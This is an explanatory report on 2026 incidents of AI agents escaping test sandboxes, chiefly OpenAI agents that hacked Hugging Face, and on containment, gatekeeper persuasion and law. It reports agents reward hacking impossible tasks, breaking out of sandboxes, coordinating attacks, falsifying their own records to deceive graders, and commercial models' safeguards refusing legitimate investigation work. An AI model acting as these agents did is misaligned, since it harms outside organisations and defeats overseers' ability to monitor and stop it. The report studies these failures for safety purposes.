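| July 5 | After an outage, staff take the affected service offline and start repairs |
| July 7 | Tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
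| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | Another alarm sounds, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack |

The break-in at Hugging Face therefore lasted between two and three days. The longer figure probably includes preparation, since agents had already taken over a customer's application on another cloud service on July 9. The containment failure lasted much longer, with almost twelve days between the agents' return to the internet and OpenAI's first move to stop them.

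OpenAI could have acted sooner. One of its teams had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the managers who handled the outage in July did not know about the messages or realise how much they mattered. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff traced the alarm to agents in an earlier run of the same test, but advised that there was no need to stop the run and let the agents carry on. The argument that detection makes containment safer depends on keepers shutting an AI down when they catch it, which OpenAI's staff did not do in this case.

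Even on July 19, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. The alarm sounded at 12:03 UTC, and they started at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. A response time that might be adequate against a human intruder gave these agents time to do a great deal.

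Hugging Face's own AI tools helped it notice the attack before OpenAI did, and it had shut the agents out by July 13. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The safeguards are an example of a broad rule that also blocks useful work.

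OpenAI has since stopped using the research model, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and paused part of the training of its newest models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes a new rule that staff must pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alarms, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to tests like this one, and thinks its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so it may work less well against a different kind of escape.

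### What the agents were trying to do

METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate, along with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

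Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon found a way to get the right final answers by cheating, but they believed that the grading system would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

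This is good evidence for Bostrom's claim that escaping would serve a very wide range of goals. Passing a test is a modest goal, and we don't need to suppose that the agents hated confinement or wanted power to explain what they did. The incident also supports Carlsmith's worry that copies of the same model might cooperate when their keepers want them to work separately. Of 533 agents that had been using the message system for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others.

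The attack weakened partly by luck. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. As a result, activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. METR could not establish why the agents stopped.

Agents also worked on falsifying records of their own actions to deceive the grading system. METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts that OpenAI gave it. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it had seen affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both findings could be correct if they concern different records. Anyone who relies on an agent's records to contain it needs to know which ones the agent can change.

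METR's three investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. This weakens METR's account, because the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule this out, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

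### Other escapes

Companies and testers reported at least six other cases. In the earliest, in March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that a model had connected to an outside server without permission and was trying to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative. This account comes from *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP that describes the case in one sentence. It is weak evidence about containment because it doesn't mention what the developers were testing, how long the activity lasted or what they changed.

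In April, Anthropic put its Claude Mythos Preview model in a restricted sandbox and told it to try to escape. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that the model succeeded, emailed the researcher in charge and published details of the escape online. AFP's account leaves out the instruction to escape, which makes the episode sound more rebellious than it was. The test still showed that the sandbox could not hold the model, and publishing the details went beyond the instruction. The researcher was lucky to learn of the escape from the email, since a model trying to stay hidden would not have sent it.

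After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three more incidents. The models had been playing capture the flag, a hacking exercise in which the player looks for a hidden piece of data. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). But somebody had misconfigured the test environment, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*), so it went unnoticed for about three months. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*).

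Anthropic began its search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It told the testing company, Irregular, and the affected organisations on July 27. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public register of incidents, reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training and strengthened its security.

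In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar accident at Irregular. Irregular had invented a target for a model to attack, but a real website had the same name. Another configuration error let the model reach the real site, and the model broke in, apparently mistaking the site for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards. Meta also revealed that one of its models had attacked another company during a test. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that Irregular ran that test too, and that a configuration error was again the cause. The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI may therefore be evidence of one weak testing set-up more than of three independent failures.

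The last case had the best response. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing whether models could attack a simulated network. It had given them internet access to download tools, but they were supposed to attack only the simulated network. The institute identified 19 events in which models went further, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used an access token that another agent had left exposed and registered accounts with outside services. The test began on July 25, and security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The institute contained the activity within about an hour, whereas OpenAI took five and a half hours on July 19 just to begin stopping its tests.

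### Bad boxes or disobedient models

People disagree about whether these incidents were mainly failures of engineering or of the models' behaviour. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, as saying that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". She thinks OpenAI's sandbox was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to the service that supplied software. She used to audit safety at nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet.

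Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the testing group Palisade Research, puts more weight on what the models did. He told AFP that they understood OpenAI did not want them to leave the sandbox and hack another company, "but they did it anyway".

If bad engineering is the main cause of escapes, they should become rare once companies build their sandboxes properly, and a model that learns its target is real should usually stop. If models knowingly break limits, they should keep looking for openings in well-built sandboxes and find more of them as they become more capable, and some should carry on even after they recognise that a target is off limits.

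The accidents at Irregular fit the first explanation best. The models had been told that nothing around them was real, and they needed no unusual skill to get out. But the configuration error does not explain everything, because the same kind of mistake had different consequences depending on the model. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the three Claude models behaved differently from one another once they had evidence that their targets were real.

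The attack on Hugging Face fits the second explanation better. One agent reasoned that attacking the company was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but also that it would help with the goal. Another stopped because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure, then resumed when a fellow agent, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical". The limit was therefore clear enough for some copies of the model to respect, and presumably the others could have refused too.

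OpenAI's sandbox is also hard to call misconfigured in the same sense as Irregular's. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents got out through flaws unknown to both OpenAI and the software's maker. OpenAI then repaired the problems it had found in early July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. A critic can still object that the repair left the connection in place, and that a stricter design would not have depended on finding every flaw.

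OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own failure to use the safeguards it gives customers. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. A hundredfold drop in the number of agents in the attack would have reduced it from about 700 to about seven. Seven agents would have achieved much less, although the first break-in did not need hundreds.

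An escape needs both an opening and a model that uses it, so the two explanations are compatible. They differ more in the remedies they suggest. Better engineering would have prevented the accidents at Irregular with little effort. It is less certain to work against models that find unknown flaws, because such a model can escape through a single opening that engineers missed. Training models to stop at a limit would help whether or not the sandbox had a hole, but the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents had already had their normal safety training.

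None of these incidents tested the strictest kind of box, a physically disconnected computer. A model that reached the internet must have been running on a computer with some connection to it, so the failures do not show that a model could escape a disconnected one. They are better evidence about the boxes companies are willing to use than about the best ones they could build. In *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026), the security analyst Jessica Ji suggests sending engineers to the data centre to work with risky models on site. This would be slow and expensive, and could not reproduce a test in which models need the internet. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, adds that companies racing one another have a strong incentive to avoid such controls unless their competitors adopt them too.

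### Why nobody can compute a failure rate

Companies report some of their escapes but rarely count the tests in which the sandbox contained the AI, so the public figures don't show how often containment fails. Ten escapes in 1,000 tests would be a failure rate of 1%, while ten in ten million would be one in a million, though even that rate could matter over enough uses.

Anthropic's search comes closest to a full count. It covered 141,006 test runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, led to the three incidents. Claude could potentially have reached the internet in all of these runs, so in many of them the box may already have failed. The figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often a possible opening led a model into somebody's real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, according to an extract published by the programmer Willison (2026), so they may be one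 accident repeated.

The rate in the Hugging Face attack was much higher. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those tests. If it launched 30,000, the 700 attackers were more than 2% of them, over 500 times Anthropic's rate. But this was a single incident in which agents recruited one another, so an average of the two rates would not describe either case.

The number of escapes is also uncertain. Anthropic found its three incidents only because another company's trouble prompted it to look, and companies that don't look for escapes can miss them. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening at the company for a while. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its sandbox. Companies also have little legal duty to report. The California and New York laws Booth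 describes apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

Containment looks safer than it is when escapes are missing from the record, and more dangerous when successes are. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many tests they ran, how strict each sandbox was and how they searched for escapes. The incidents still show that the sandboxes leading companies used in 2026 could not be relied on to hold their most capable models.

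### Containing more capable models

These incidents did limited harm, partly because the agents had modest aims. The ones that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to deceive human reviewers as well as the automated graders. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

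In its August account, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and writes that its models are becoming capable enough that a real loss of control could occur. It expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. People who download such a model can choose to run it without a sandbox.

More capable models may also be harder to catch. Ladish, quoted in *When the sandbox isn’t safe*, expects containment to get harder because models will become better at hiding their behaviour. The July agents wrote openly about their plans, even those to deceive the graders, so OpenAI thinks monitoring their reasoning would have caught them. The same monitoring would be much less useful against a model that kept its plans out of its written reasoning.

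OpenAI has responded partly by slowing down. In August, it was keeping its largest planned training run of one kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also thought its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, and decided to monitor their reasoning whenever they use tools. Such precautions have to cover models that OpenAI never intends to release, since one of them did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

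## Whether the people guarding an AI can be relied on

OpenAI's staff made their own mistake when they saw the alarm of June 27 and let the agents continue. No account of the 2026 escapes describes a model persuading a person to open its sandbox. But Chalmers expected a superintelligence to escape that way, and someone always has the power to open a box or ignore its alarms.

### The AI-box game

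In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a boxed AI would be harmless because they could always refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI in a text chat while one of them played the gatekeeper, who could resolve beforehand, however firmly, never to let him out. The game would last at least two hours, and if he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper $10. He played once in March and again, for $20, in July, and both gatekeepers let him out.

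Yudkowsky then wrote down rules for future games. The AI player may lie but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but can drop out of character or answer no every time. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count, because the release has to be voluntary. The gatekeeper decides without consulting friends or a committee. The AI player decides the result of any test in the game, so if the AI offers a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it works. Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought people who read a transcript would tell themselves that they would have held out.

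He later played three more games for much larger sums, winning the first and losing the other two, and then stopped. The gatekeeper who released him later wrote that they hadn't cared about the money going in and still favoured boxing where it made sense. Another player, Justin Corwin, played the AI in 26 games without a time limit and escaped in many but not all of them.

The pseudonymous player Tuxedage, in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, reported two losses that brought their record to three wins and three losses. Tuxedage chose opponents by how much they would pay, which was $300 a game, or $750 if Tuxedage won. Before these two games, the gatekeepers put Tuxedage's chances at 2% and under 1%, while Tuxedage put them at 90% and 85%. If Tuxedage's figures had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been 1.5%, though Tuxedage made the first estimate before a rule change made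 the game harder. The gatekeepers had been overconfident too, since both said afterwards that they had nearly given in, and both thought Tuxedage would beat an average person most of the time.

Other people have since tried the game, with mixed results. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* let the AI out. In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper won under the rules by not letting the AI out, but within the story had given it access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and let it release tiny robots into the atmosphere. A real AI with that much access would hardly have needed to get out to affect the outside world.

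The game does refute the claim that nobody could be talked into opening the box, provided the players reported the results honestly. Some people who had firmly expected to refuse were persuaded by another human within hours, with nothing to gain, and one clear case is enough. Secrecy makes the reports hard to check, and a gatekeeper might have given in to help make the point. But if the person playing the AI was arranging his wins, it would be odd for him to accept large stakes and lose twice.

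The results of the AI-box games, which Yudkowsky himself called "strictly anecdotal evidence", can't be used to estimate how often a guard would fail. Playing the AI, Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together got out in six of eleven games. That would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 83% even if their opponents had been a random sample of guards, and they were far from random. Yudkowsky at first played only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, while Tuxedage's opponents paid to find out how somebody might do it. Nobody knows how many other games went unreported.

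The rules also make the gatekeeper's job harder in some ways and easier in others. A real guard would have far more than $20 at stake and could test the AI's promises, talk to colleagues or go home and think. But a real AI might have a cure for cancer, which is a better reason to open the box than a pretend cure. The ban on committees matters most for anyone designing a box, because it excludes the obvious precaution of requiring several people to agree. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but left them for others to run.

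### What AI persuaders can do to an opinion

Controlled experiments avoid most of these weaknesses, but they test easier persuasion tasks than convincing a guard to open the box. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz with two possible answers to each question. Some people took the quiz alone, and others while chatting with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

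Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, they gave it 46% of the time. That figure overstates Claude's influence, because people who took the quiz alone already got about 30% of the answers wrong. With Claude misleading them, they got 45% wrong, or about 15 more wrong answers in every 100. Human persuaders added about eight. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders from the first experiment, but it was still better at misleading people.

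Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points at the start to roughly four by the tenth question. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. On later questions, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who had the same experience with a human persuader trusted that person no less afterwards. This is encouraging for gatekeepers, since an AI they catch lying loses influence over them. But the quiz takers could catch Claude only because they already knew some of the answers, and people build a superintelligence largely to answer questions they can't answer themselves.

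The largest experiments on AI persuasion have been about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 issues. The most persuasive model shifted people's agreement by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

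Many of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, AI was more persuasive than every group of human persuaders they recruited.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | Points by which AI did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
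| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Eight hours of coaching for 43 of the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. When the models had to write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, they did no better than the coached debaters. A gatekeeper can impose the same restriction, which is a practical reason for using a narrow channel. The restriction would not make the AI harmless, because it would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater.

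AI is not always more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that disagreed widely, including some that found AI less persuasive. Differences in the setting explained much of the disagreement. The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a guard could still open the box on the day of the conversation, before the effect faded.

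### From an opinion to a broken rule

Suppose a guard's support for releasing an AI is 5 out of 100. A conversation that adds 12 points raises it to 17, but the guard still thinks release is a bad idea. But an average can hide larger changes in a few people. When an AI argued for a position, 48% of the people who had initially opposed it ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% when a human argued for it. On most of these issues, people probably had no professional duty and little to lose by changing their minds.

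AI models can also persuade people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. A laboratory that measured only how far a model shifted its staff's opinions might therefore learn little about whether the staff would do what the model asked.

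The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who already sympathised. If guards are similar, an AI would be more likely to win its release from a guard who privately thinks the box is cruel or unnecessary but has not acted on it than from one who firmly opposes release. Employers could try to avoid hiring sympathetic guards, but a guard's sympathies may change after months of talking to the AI.

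Signing a petition takes a minute and breaks no rule, whereas a guard who releases an AI may lose a career or go to prison, and has been warned about such requests in training. Nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment in which an AI tries to get a trained guard to break a serious rule. Such an experiment would be hard to design, because guards who knew the danger was imaginary might give in more easily than they would at work.

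Long contact with an AI may matter less than it seems. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some of them were given a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot moved another group's views by 0.36. On one question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the secret persuasion changed 1% of votes and the open argument changed 21%.

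Much of the reason was that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers had added prompts about economics, 40% of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on the others was about

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of an open argument. This is some comfort to an analyst who works with an agent all day. But the agent's own permissions are a much more natural topic at work than basic income is in a chat about a holiday, and a gatekeeper cannot ignore the AI, because listening to it is the job.

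The experiments give limited support to the idea that a more capable AI would be irresistibly persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, going from a 12-point effect to a 50-point one would take about 24 tenfold increases, which is physically absurd. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, so developers can gain more from training methods than from size. Nobody can safely extend the estimate to a superintelligence, which might persuade people in ways that none of these models could, though the trend provides no evidence that it would.

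An AI might get around its guards by swaying their judgment, without persuading anyone to break a rule. Guards have to decide whether an alarm is false, whether a request falls within the permitted limits and whether a test result is reassuring. A shift of a few points could change a close decision. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that an AI with aims of its own could influence the people who audit it.

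The number of people with access matters as well. If any one of 200 employees could release an AI, and each had an independent 1% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Even without stronger-willed guards, a laboratory can therefore make its box much safer by limiting who may open it and, as Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest, requiring several of those people to agree.

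### People who took an AI's side

In 2021, Google engineer Blake Lemoine was assigned to test whether LaMDA, the company's conversational model, produced hateful or discriminatory language. After months of conversations with it, he concluded that it was sentient, with feelings and experiences of its own. Google's reviewers rejected his evidence. In June 2022 he made his claim public and published an edited transcript. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

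Lemoine told Wired that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, and that he had invited one to his home to talk to it. He also wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. A person whose job was to examine an AI had broken his employer's rules on its behalf. The AI-box game was supposed to test whether this could happen, though in this case nobody had instructed LaMDA to persuade him.

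The second case involved many more people and no guards. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend or partner. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI retired the model as planned.

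Both cases look a little like a hybrid. Each AI lacked a legal voice, money and the ability to act in public, and people supplied these. Lemoine's case is closer to a hybrid, because by his account LaMDA asked for something and he arranged it. It also illustrates the premise that a hybrid's guard is part of the hybrid. But the two acted as one system only if LaMDA's side of the exchange guided what they did, and the transcript suggests that Lemoine did most of the guiding. Early in it, he told LaMDA he assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. A model trained to carry on a conversation will often agree with such a suggestion. Google had already demonstrated that LaMDA could speak as something it was not, in that case the dwarf planet Pluto.

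In GPT-4o's case, the simpler explanation is that users were attached to a product. Attachment alone can be enough to make a company reverse a decision. When Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985, angry customers made it bring back the old one within three months. GPT-4o's users had stronger reasons to object, because the model had talked with them about their lives and its replacement had a different manner, but their reaction can be explained without assuming that the model wanted to survive. It would be evidence that GPT-4o had steered them if, for example, it had raised its own retirement with users who had not mentioned it and urged them to resist.

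People's attachment to an AI can make it harder to switch off, even if the AI has no aims. If companies keep the models that people defend and retire the rest, they will tend to keep whatever qualities make people defend a model. A developer might even encourage this unintentionally by training models to please their users.

The AI's defenders did not control the off switch in either case. Google could dismiss Lemoine because he had no power to release LaMDA and his colleagues did not share his view. In 2025, OpenAI gave in to users who wanted to keep GPT-4o, when doing so meant keeping paying customers, but it refused them six months later, when few people still used the model. Such pressure would be more serious if the people attached to a model were its operators, or if a company got most of its income from a model it had come to think was dangerous.

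## Whether the law can limit or switch off a hybrid

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o despite its users' protests because the model ran on OpenAI's computers and no user had a right to keep it. An AI inside someone's body might be better protected, since switching it off could injure a person who has rights, but an Australian patient's experience suggests that this protection is weaker than it seems.

### A patient who lost her implant

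In 2010, Rita Leggett, a 49-year-old with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of a brain implant from NeuroVista. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, electrodes read her brain activity while a small computer looked for patterns that suggested a seizure was coming. When it found them, the device warned her, and she took a drug to prevent the seizure. Leggett had been having about three seizures a month, and she had none in the two years of the trial.

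Investors were uneasy about a product that required brain surgery, and NeuroVista went bankrupt. The battery lasted only three years, so the implant had to come out. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage, but she had to give it up and her seizures came back.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) reports interviews with the patient over six years. She had felt more capable with the implant, and its removal caused her lasting trauma. The researchers concluded that she had lost abilities the implant had given her, and that this might have infringed her rights. They knew of no earlier report of such a case.

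Taking the device out harmed her. Some of her distress may have come from losing a treatment that worked, and interviews with one patient cannot separate this from the loss of something she considered part of herself.

The Star-Telegram reports that Marcello Ienca argued that if an implant can become part of a person's self, nobody should remove it without consent unless removal is medically necessary. If a hybrid included a dangerous AI, this rule would protect the AI almost completely, because a threat to other people does not make removal medically necessary. But Ienca was discussing a device that predicted seizures, and he might allow an exception for one that endangered others.

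The law gave Leggett no such protection. The researchers appealed to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects physical and mental integrity, but the Charter does not apply in Australia. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) explain in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs* that the organisers of a trial have no legal duty to maintain an implant afterwards unless they accept one in the trial agreement, which they usually don't. Implants need new batteries, recalibration and software updates. If Leggett had refused the operation, she would have kept an unsupported device that would eventually have stopped working.

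Other patients face similar problems. *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes how people in the US whose severe depression improves with an experimental implant may be unable to keep it working after the clinical trial ends, for example because their insurers refuse to pay.

A government that wanted to disable an implant might therefore succeed by pressuring the manufacturer, without challenging the patient's rights in court. But Leggett's case does not show that a court would order an unwilling patient to have brain surgery for other people's safety. NeuroVista had run out of money, and no authority was trying to restrain her.

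Manufacturers also have legal control over the technology. *Patents over ‘technologies’* points out that they can hold patents on the hardware of a device such as a pacemaker and copyright in its software. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep these rights once a device has become part of someone's body. Giving the rights to the patient would help people like Leggett but also remove one way to restrain a dangerous hybrid.

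Another option is to require everyone who gets an advanced implant to agree in advance that the authorities may disable it. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, give a reason to doubt that this would be enough. A patient may validly agree to removal before the operation but cannot yet know what depending on the device will be like. If they later depend on it and experience it as part of themselves, Zhao and Lin want doctors to reassess their consent before removing it.

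The argument concerns what is morally binding, so a court might still enforce the original agreement. Asking again also has a drawback, because an AI implant that can influence its owner's judgement might affect the answer.

### Laws that protect the brain

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that its headset had collected from a former senator's brain, according to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*. A year later, the public health authority decided that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not market it for diagnosis or treatment. The rules for such devices therefore did not apply. A bill with more detailed rules was still before the Chamber of Deputies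 in April 2026.

The ruling makes the company's part of a hybrid easier to restrain, since a court can order the company to delete data that its software may need. But the same protection could make a hybrid harder to inspect. Investigators who suspected that an AI was influencing its owner through an implant would want to see the device's records of brain activity, which the constitution protects.

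Five US states have passed laws on brain data: Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, which the governor had not yet signed when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Most of these laws extend existing privacy rules. Connecticut, for example, generally forbids companies to process brain data unless the processing is reasonably necessary or the customer expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026).

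Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News that the laws in Colorado, California and Montana are meant to protect the data, not to regulate the AI that uses it. They therefore do little to restrain a willing hybrid, because its human member can consent to sharing everything with the AI.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) is broader. It recognises six rights, including protection from unauthorised changes to "mental functions critical to personality". An AI that changed its owner's personality without permission would violate this right. An official who switched off an implant might also violate it, if the owner's personality had come to depend on the device. Much depends on who can authorise a change, which the act leaves open. The act sets no penalties, and an advisory council is to recommend definitions and further protections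 by January 2027.

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it asks governments to ban enhancements that undermine human dignity, identity or equal opportunity, and to decide which others are acceptable. Such rules would make hybrids easier to control because governments could apply them before people received implants, so nobody would have to lose one.

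UNESCO's recommendation would also limit what governments can do to people with implants. It asks governments to ensure that nobody uses neurotechnology for social control or to enforce political conformity. This is meant to prevent the kind of abuse Rafferty fears, but a government planning a permanent dictatorship would be unlikely to follow a voluntary recommendation.

### Human oversight and AI personhood

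Most people who work closely with an AI have no implant, so laws about the brain do not affect them, but the EU's AI Act may. The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it.

This duty makes a hybrid easier to restrain because somebody must have a way to switch off the AI. But that person will often work for the organisation that uses the AI, and may depend on the AI as much as their colleagues do. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such general rule for an analyst who approves an agent's work. The Act exempts people who use an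 AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users.

The oversight duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier delayed it, as White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to AI embedded in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). National Law Review counts medical devices among the regulated products, so the later date would generally apply to AI in a medical implant. Ordinary medical-device law covers such implants in the meantime.

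The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. One prohibits AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The preamble mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of doing this. The ban gives authorities a reason to act against an AI that manipulates its human partner, provided they can detect the manipulation.

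In the US, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Under these laws, the AI part of a hybrid cannot go to court to defend a right to keep running, which makes it easier to switch off. No American court had recognised such a right before them, so the laws mainly make it harder to establish one later.

Denying rights to an AI does not remove the rights of the person who depends on it. Leggett's defenders argued that taking out her implant violated her rights, without claiming that the implant had any. A company is also a legal person, so an AI that helps to run one can use the company's money and contracts without owning anything. Laws that deny rights to AI would matter more for an emulated mind. If they covered it, its operators could delete it like any other program, even if it had the thoughts and feelings of the person it came from.

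The law could also change in favour of hybrids. Clarke thought the first cyborgs would be unlikely to give up any human rights and might demand extra ones because they were superior. He thought security or defence interests might shape these first cyborgs, and that the extra rights would then probably concern violence against enemies. A government that had paid for such people might not want to restrain them.

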